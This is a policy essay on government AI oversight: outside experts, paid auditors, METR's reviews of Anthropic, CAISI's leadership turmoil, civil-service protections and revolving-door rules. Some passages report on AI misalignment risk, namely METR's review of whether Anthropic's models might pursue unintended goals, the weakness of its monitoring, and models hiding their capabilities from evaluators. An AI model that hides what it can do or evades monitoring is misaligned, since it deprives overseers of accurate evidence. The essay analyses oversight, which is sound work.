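### Four kinds of outside expert

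Outside experts fall into four groups: contractors, advisory panels, independent evaluators, and auditors paid by the company under review. The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. The table compares METR with an ordinary contractor, the EU's scientific panel, and the auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire.

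| | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | What the expert may see | Who must respond to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Agency | Agency | Whatever the contract covers | The official in charge of the contract |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Public evidence, and what the Commission obtains | Nobody, though the AI Office may act |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic decides whom to admit | Mostly donors | What Anthropic shows it | Nobody |
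| Auditor under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | What the developer and auditor agree | Nobody outside the company |

The table leaves out experts on loan from universities because they work as officials during the loan. An agency has the most control over contractors, but a contractor who wants another contract has a reason to please the agency.

### What an agency must know to buy AI

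The best evidence on contractors comes from agencies that bought AI systems from them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases: four each at the Defense and Homeland Security departments, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. The purchases include a chatbot for building maintenance, face-matching software for airports, and Maven, which picks out possible military targets in images for people to assess. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at the four agencies and the Commerce Department.

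Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and the shortage affected every stage of buying. An agency needs experts to work out what data and computing a system will require before it asks for bids, and then to compare the proposals. Veterans Affairs officials who were buying a system to help process benefit claims struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. After the contract is awarded, experts have to check the vendor's performance. Officials at Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, which was buying software to detect unusual network activity, reported delays because they could not get enough data scientists and security specialists.

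These are the officials' own accounts, and the 13 purchases do not represent federal buying as a whole. GAO also picked out problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed them with the rest, which partly explains why the agencies were unanimous. GAO's four recommendations are about recording lessons from past purchases and do not mention hiring.

The individual cases are more useful because they show what a buyer has to know, including exactly what the system should do. Maven began without well-defined requirements, and its officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The officials later added performance measures to follow-on contracts, and they used small contracts to test several vendors' products before committing to larger ones.

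A buyer also has to know what the alternatives can do. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The agency could not have learned that from a vendor's accuracy figures alone. Judging a price also takes expertise. The Army rejected a proposal to charge about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI software. The licence fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year.

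A model's performance can also change with the setting. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not write this down, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might never have learned of it.

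A buyer cannot simply ask for a certificate, since NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet. The White House budget office advises agencies to run their own tests on data that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot access. Even a fair test can mislead a buyer who knows no statistics. Suppose two vendors each process a separate random sample of 500 past claims, and one gets 92 percent right while the other gets 90 percent. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

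√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The better vendor's 2-point lead is barely larger than that, so the agency should not pay much extra for it. The agency would need about 1,600 claims per vendor for a lead of this size to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

An agency could hire a consultant to run the test, but it would then have to judge the consultant, who might hope to work for one of the vendors later.

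### The EU's scientific panel

With a standing panel, officials don't need to find a new adviser for each question. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to select a scientific panel of experts on general-purpose models, who must be independent of AI developers. The Commission planned for 60 members on renewable two-year terms.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the EU AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk, which would put heavier duties on the developer. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. Panel members can gather evidence themselves or ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

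The AI Office may respond to an alert by using its powers to request documents or evaluate the model, after informing a board of national representatives, but the Act does not require it to use them. Since the office can also open an evaluation without an alert, the panel's main contribution is to make a suspicion harder to ignore. That could matter a good deal if the office had already cleared a model and was reluctant to reopen the case.

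The panel cannot make up for a lack of experts in the office itself. Without them, the office could only follow every alert or ignore the ones it did not understand. Requiring members to be independent also limits who can join the panel, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

### Auditors whom the companies pay

Under the American arrangement, the companies bear the cost and keep most of the control. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines.

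By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

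"Auditor" has a looser meaning here than in accounting, where legal standards limit an auditor's ties to the client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a promise to work with external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI counts its November agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the evaluation company Apollo Research, as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four are good choices but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

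An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues measured the effect in an experiment in Gujarat, published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private firms to audit their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also rewarded auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and those plants polluted less.

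The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not show which one mattered most. A government could still copy the whole arrangement for AI, in which case companies would pay into a common fund, a public office would assign auditors at random from an approved list, and officials would repeat a sample of the tests. The office would need its own experts to approve the list and repeat the tests. Their job would be harder than in Gujarat, because measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than finding out whether a model is hiding what it can do.

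### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Evaluators who take no money from developers avoid part of this problem. METR relies on donations and cannot accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. It has taken no funding from the companies either, although they give it extensive free access to their models. UK AISI is among its funders, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical help.

In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts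 of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic.

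Jurkovic and colleagues could judge Anthropic's argument, but they could not determine whether its models had dangerous goals. Their reassurance is also temporary, because a risk that is low only while models are weak must be reassessed with each stronger model.

METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

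The public learned little of the evidence for this because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Even Anthropic's own researchers found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

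METR's findings may influence Anthropic, but METR cannot compel the company to act. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that this risk was low for the July models but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it had based this on what it expected from future models, so it is unclear how much METR's review influenced the statement.

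Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses such ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges is right about authority but goes too far on independence, since METR has repeatedly published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Even so, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

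A regulator with legal powers could fill part of this gap. The EU AI Office, for example, can demand documents from a developer, so it could ask for the redacted evidence and compare it with METR's conclusions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Legal power does not help much if a regulator no longer understands the work it delegates. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. The FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

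Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small change to an existing system. In 2016, it increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it. A second report, in 2021, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international group of aviation authorities had already found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

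Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived a larger staff too. After the first crash, the FAA's own experts estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency still let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

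Having the FAA do all the work itself was hardly realistic either. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that this would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress therefore kept delegation when it reformed the system in 2020 but added conditions. The FAA may not delegate certain critical safety findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react, and it now has a say in which of the manufacturer's employees may act on its behalf.

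A similar rule would suit AI. A developer or its auditor could run the tests, but only after officials had examined the most important assumptions, such as how much effort the testers will put into eliciting the model's capabilities. The White House accord gives the government less control than the FAA had over Boeing, because the FAA could always take work back from the company.

### What officials have to keep

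Outsiders can do work that another competent team could repeat, such as running tests, reviewing code or searching transcripts for signs of deception. Specialists who do this every day will often do it better than officials. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Officials have to decide what to test for, whether the results are good enough to act on, and how much risk the public should bear. American contracting rules reserve "inherently governmental" work, such as setting policy, for government employees. But a contractor may lawfully write the recommendation, and an official who cannot assess it will usually sign it, so the contractor in effect makes the decision.

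Checking outsiders' work takes far fewer people than doing it. If one in ten of an auditor's results was wrong, and officials repeated 20 randomly chosen tests, their chance of finding at least one error would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If one in 20 was wrong, the chance would be 64 percent. A handful of evaluators could check several auditors a year this way, provided that developers were required to give them access. Random checks could still miss a single wrong result that hides a catastrophic risk, so the evaluators should also repeat the few tests that matter most to the decision.

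## Keeping expert officials in post and independent

A few evaluators can check several auditors only if they stay in their jobs and are free to report what they find. An official is independent of her political superiors if they cannot rewrite or suppress her findings, or punish her for them. She is independent of industry if her judgement does not depend on a company's money, the hope of a job there, or the company's willingness to keep sharing its models. An office can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a regulator's staff may go easy on firms they hope to join, even if their minister never interferes. An office that takes nothing from industry may still drop a finding because the president would dislike it.

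Independent officials can still be accountable. They have to explain their work, and someone can correct them, or dismiss them for doing it badly. If a tester finds that a model is dangerous, a minister can read the finding, leave the model on the market and explain why without compromising the tester's independence. Asking the tester to tone the finding down would compromise it.

### CAISSI since 2025

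Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 after a year in the post. Insurance Journal (2025) credits her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new mission. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the US Department of Commerce statement. The unit would still test models for national security risks, but it would also be the industry's main point of contact in government. An office with both duties has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

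In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the unit and replaced him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes a department official as saying only that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with the company.

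His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the post was still vacant, and no one seems to have been appointed since.

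The unit was also losing control over what it could publish. In May, the department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told the unit to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources.

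The pause drew objections from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, pointed out in a letter that the unit's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The unit did keep publishing about Chinese models. NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, released in June and August, and a joint assessment with UK AISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Khanna complained that the new assessments no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told the unit to study in its own AI plan. NIST lists no evaluation of a named American model since the pause. The public can therefore still learn about some faults in Chinese models, but it has no comparable reports on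 the American models that far more Americans use.

In October, the White House planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. CAISSI still formally reports to the director of NIST, but if the account is right, much of the real authority has gone to Kratsios and Cairncross.

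### Less independence or more influence

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. This argument has some merit. In June, the people who decided to restrict Anthropic's models were in or near the White House, and they appear to have relied on a report from Amazon and a quick review by the National Security Agency. If CAISI's senior staff had worked nearby, someone might have asked them whether the jailbreak was unusual. A testing unit that can't restrict models itself has influence only if the people who can restrict them listen to it.

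A larger budget would be another sign of greater influence. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that it could use more, partly because the specialists it needs can easily earn more elsewhere. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The committee backed the bill unanimously. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment proposing that amount because nobody could yet say what the work would cost.

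Neither chamber seems to have passed the bill since. Even if it became law, Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money. On 30 September, NIST still listed no vacancies at the unit.

Burns lost the job and the reports on American models stopped, both of which weakened CAISI's independence. The promised permanent director, extra money and extra staff had not arrived by early December. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, and it would be wrong to assume that someone has. But outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because the arrangement is informal and the reports are unpublished.

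The two readings are compatible, since an adviser can gain influence with a president and lose the freedom to contradict him in public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the American employment figures, offers a partial model for keeping CAISSI's staff close to the White House without making them its spokespeople. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it published weak figures, and said without evidence that they were rigged. Her four-year term did not protect her, because the law lets the president end it early. But the public already had the figures. The bureau announces its publication dates long in advance, so officials cannot withhold bad figures without the public noticing.

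CAISSI could adopt a similar rule and publish a summary of every evaluation a fixed number of days after a model's release, leaving out details that would help attackers. Officials who wanted to suppress a finding would then have to miss a public deadline. The rule would be harder to keep than the labour bureau's, because some findings are classified and companies could refuse to share models on those terms.

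### The cuts of 2025

CAISI's troubles came during large cuts to the whole federal workforce. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined. The agencies' combined workforce fell by more than 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026. About 65 percent of the departures came in the second half of 2025, when people who had accepted an offer to resign early and stay on the payroll for some months left. Such an offer appeals most to people who can easily find other work, which probably includes many AI specialists.

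GAO's figures do not show how many of those who left understood AI, and department totals can hide losses in the offices that matter most. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by only about 1 percent. But its cybersecurity agency, CISA, shrank by 28 percent, from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk. Under the June order, CISA's director is one of the officials who must develop the classified benchmark for AI models.

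The best-documented loss of AI staff is at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026) reports that the agency lost dozens of people involved in AI work, and that 63 people left its research and statistics unit. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the IRS had not identified which AI skills it needed and had no plan to fill the gaps, although it intended to start more AI projects. Its inventory of AI uses was also incomplete. An agency in this position may not know whether the people who left were the only ones who understood a particular system. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to draw up an AI workforce plan.

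### Who is easiest to dismiss

A federal employee who has finished her probation is usually entitled to notice, reasons and a chance to reply before her agency dismisses her. She can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is outside the agency. An employee still on probation gets little more than written notice and can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination over party politics. A government that wants quick cuts will therefore start with recent recruits, however good they are. This happened in February 2025, when recruits from the AI hiring surge were among those at risk.

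In September 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing the mass dismissals. He declined to order agencies to reinstate the employees because too much had changed in the meantime. Even if he had, a specialist with a good outside offer would probably not have waited seven months for the ruling.

An executive order of April 2025 made probation riskier still. A new employee now loses her job when her probation ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her serves the public interest, whereas previously she stayed on unless the agency acted to dismiss her. There is a reasonable case for making managers decide, because agencies had often let weak recruits become permanent by default. But a good evaluator can now lose her job because her manager forgot the form or chose not to sign it after a disagreement.

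Experienced officials face a different risk, which is losing their job protections. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a plan from his first term to make policy officials easier to dismiss, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February 2026. The rule creates a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff who help make or advocate policy, or who hold confidential posts. The president decides which positions to move into it. OPM expected about 50,000, or 2 percent of the workforce. Agencies must still fill these jobs by merit and may not demand political loyalty. But the people in them lose the usual procedure before dismissal and the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Their own agencies, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, handle their complaints of retaliation for reporting wrongdoing.

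The administration argues that accountability requires making policy officials easier to remove, because they can obstruct the policies voters chose a president to carry out and are almost impossible to dismiss. Trump's order cited a survey in which only 26 percent of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove a poor performer, and 41 percent that they could remove someone for serious misconduct. This is a real problem, although quicker appeals would address it more directly. The ban on loyalty tests is harder to rely on now that an official who believes she lost her job for political reasons cannot take that claim to the board.

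An engineer whose tests show that a model is dangerous would probably keep her protection, since testing is not policy work. The manager who turns her results into a memo recommending action could lose his if the president moved his post into the new schedule. He would then have a reason to soften the memo, and her protection would matter less because her results reach the minister only through him.

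### Why secure jobs might produce experts

Protection from dismissal is usually defended as a way to prevent patronage. Sean Gailmard and John Patty gave a second reason for it in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). Their model concerns knowledge that takes effort to acquire and is of little use outside government, such as how a programme works in practice. Some officials in the model care about policy, and others care only about pay and an easy workload. Congress cannot order either kind to become an expert, but it can offer them discretion, meaning some freedom to shape policy, which appeals only to the officials who care about policy.

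A simplified version shows why discretion has to come with job security. Suppose an official faces a chance *q* of losing her post each year, so she can expect to spend 1/*q* years in it. Her superiors follow her advice a fraction *d* of the time. If learning the job costs her as much effort as *c* years of influence are worth to her, she will make that effort only if

*d*/*q* > *c*.

Suppose *c* = 3. If her yearly risk of removal is 10 percent and her superiors always listen, she can expect ten years of influence, so learning is well worth it. If the risk is 40 percent, she can expect only two and a half years, so she does not bother to learn. Job security alone is not enough, though. If the risk is 10 percent but her superiors follow her advice only a fifth of the time, she can expect two years of influence and again does not bother.

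Giving officials job security and some discretion over policy so that they become experts has two drawbacks. The officials who become experts are the ones with strong views on policy, and the government has to let them act on those views to some extent. Officials without such views never learn much, but job security protects them too. AI testing units have the first problem more than the second. People who take a large pay cut to test dangerous models generally believe that the danger is serious, and a minister who does not share that belief may suspect that it biases their findings.

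The model's assumption that expertise has little value outside government fits AI badly. Experience in testing frontier models is worth a great deal elsewhere, so a specialist on a two-year contract has good reason to acquire it even if she expects to leave. The model applies better to other knowledge the job requires, such as what evidence a court will accept or which developers have given incomplete answers before. Job security does most to encourage officials to acquire this second kind of knowledge, because no AI company will pay them to learn it.

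### Does political disagreement harm performance?

Critics of job protection can reply that officials who dislike the president will work less hard for him. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu tested this in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data, which show many officials' party. Career civil servants stayed when the president changed, unlike political appointees, so at any time many of them were working for a president of the other party.

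The researchers then looked at officers who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer's contracts under presidents of her own party and of the other party, so differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans can't explain the results. When the officer and president were from different parties, cost overruns were higher by 8 percent of the average overrun. If the average overrun were 10 percent of a contract's price, a mismatch would raise it to 10.8 percent. Spenkuch and his colleagues think the most likely reason is low morale.

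This is good evidence that disagreement raises costs, but only modestly. Replacing mismatched officers with loyal ones could easily raise them more. In the purchasing study by Decarolis and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in an office's competence cut overruns by 29 percent. If the effect works equally in reverse, a government that replaced its mismatched officers would lose the whole gain once competence fell by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different contracts and methods.

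The overruns also don't test Gailmard and Patty's main claim, because every career officer in the data had job protection, which left no unprotected group whose learning could be compared with theirs. A study of Brazilian municipalities by Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) comes closer to testing it. They looked at close mayoral elections, where it was nearly a matter of chance whether a new party took over. New mayors replaced many local staff, including school heads, and pupils' test scores in municipal schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. The result shows that disruption does harm, but not how much of that harm came from lost knowledge rather than the other effects of a chaotic year.

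For AI, the more worrying effect, which neither study could measure, is that an evaluator who wants to please or annoy her superiors can choose a weaker or stronger method of eliciting a model's capabilities and still report the result accurately. An officer cannot easily disguise a contract's final cost. Having a second team repeat some of the evaluator's tests would protect against this better than any rule about her politics.

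### Recruits from AI companies

Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Governments deal with the resulting conflicts of interest through recusal, in which an official stays out of a matter, and divestment, in which she sells the investment that causes the conflict. Cooling-off rules impose a waiting period, either before she may deal with a former employer or after she leaves government. The main American rules apply at four stages:

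| Stage | Rule | What it means for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares | A criminal law bars work on particular matters that affect her own finances | She sells the shares or stays out of those matters |
| First year in post | She normally stays out of matters involving her former employer, unless the agency permits it | Someone else tests that company's models |
| Seeking the next job | She stays out of matters affecting a company she is negotiating with | She stops testing its models once talks begin |
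| After leaving | She may never represent others to the government on a specific case she worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year | She may join the company but not argue her old case |

Divestment can be very expensive. An official who has to sell shares can defer the tax on her gains, but she gives up whatever the shares would have earned. If she sold $2 million of shares and their value then tripled, she would have missed out on $4 million, about 20 years of salary at the federal ceiling. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell.

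Recusal has fewer drawbacks, and it works well in a team. If two of ten evaluators come from the same developer, the other eight can test its models. It works much worse for the person in charge, because a director who could not deal with Anthropic for a year would have to leave some of her most important decisions to a deputy. That would have been a fair objection to appointing Burns, and the White House could have raised it before he started.

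The Washington Post's sources said Burns was removed over a concern about Anthropic, which the administration was fighting, according to a copy of the report reposted on longform.social. A general concern about industry influence would have applied equally to a recruit from any AI company. The report also cites an online post by Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, who wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. If so, Burns had already dealt with the most serious financial conflict, and the next candidate from a leading developer will know that giving up shares may not be enough to keep the job.

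Conflicts can also be indirect. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes the case of Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House while on loan from Georgetown University. His research centre there got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The connection is remote, and the government reimbursed the university for Buchanan's salary, so there is little to suggest that anyone paid for favourable treatment. The stronger objection is that the foundation supports so many of the people who study AI risk that one donor's view of it could become common among officials. Ethics rules about shares and salaries do not address that, but publishing who pays for each official on loan would at least let others see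 it.

### Officials who leave for industry

Officials' moves into industry worry critics more, because an official can start to please a future employer long before leaving. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found signs of it among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, particularly in years when those firms were recruiting. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them less.

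But a future employer may also want someone who has shown skill, and regulating strictly could be the best way to show it. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally pursued their SEC cases more aggressively. The study also found signs, though weaker, that those based in Washington had been lenient.

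The nature of the two jobs may explain much of the difference in results. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people check, and a lenient decision benefits the firm directly. The commission's lawyers argue in court, where the firms that might hire them can see how good they are, and a law firm gains little from hiring a weak opponent.

An AI evaluator who hopes for a job in industry could have reason to be either rigorous or lenient, depending on whether her work is published. If CAISSI published its evaluations, a tester who found a flaw that the developer had missed would gain a reputation with companies and universities across the field. When the reports stay secret, the developer may be the only outsider who knows how hard she looked, so she has more to gain from being pleasant to work with. Publication would therefore reduce the risk that her job hopes weaken her evaluations,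 as well as protecting her from political pressure.

### The cost of strict rules

Governments could go further and bar officials from joining companies they have overseen. American law mostly lets former officials choose any employer but restricts what they can do for it. However, certain officials who handled contracts worth more than $10 million may not take pay from the contractor for a year. The EU is stricter. Its officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid it if it conflicts with the EU's interests. British rules can delay a senior official's new job, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years.

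Limits on where officials can work after leaving government deter some of the people a regulator needs. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) compared American states with and without such limits for the commissioners who regulate electricity and telephone companies. Commissioners in states with limits were less likely to move into industry, as intended, but they also had less expertise.

The effect on AI testers could be stronger, because the pool is small and outside salaries are high. Suppose a rule barred an evaluator from joining any AI developer for a year after she left government, and she earned $200,000 elsewhere that year instead of the $300,000 a developer would have paid. If she had served for two years, the rule would have cost her $50,000 for each year of service. That would cancel out the largest recruitment incentive, $49,300, that an agency can normally offer someone at the federal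 pay ceiling.

The government could pay her during the waiting period, as some banks and trading firms do to keep departing staff away from competitors. A year at the pay ceiling would cost $197,200, about 2 percent of CAISSI's present budget, so five departures a year would take a tenth of it. That is too much to pay for every engineer, but the government could afford it for the few people who decide a report's findings about a company. The others could take jobs at developers without waiting, if they stopped working on a developer's models as soon as they began to discuss a job there.
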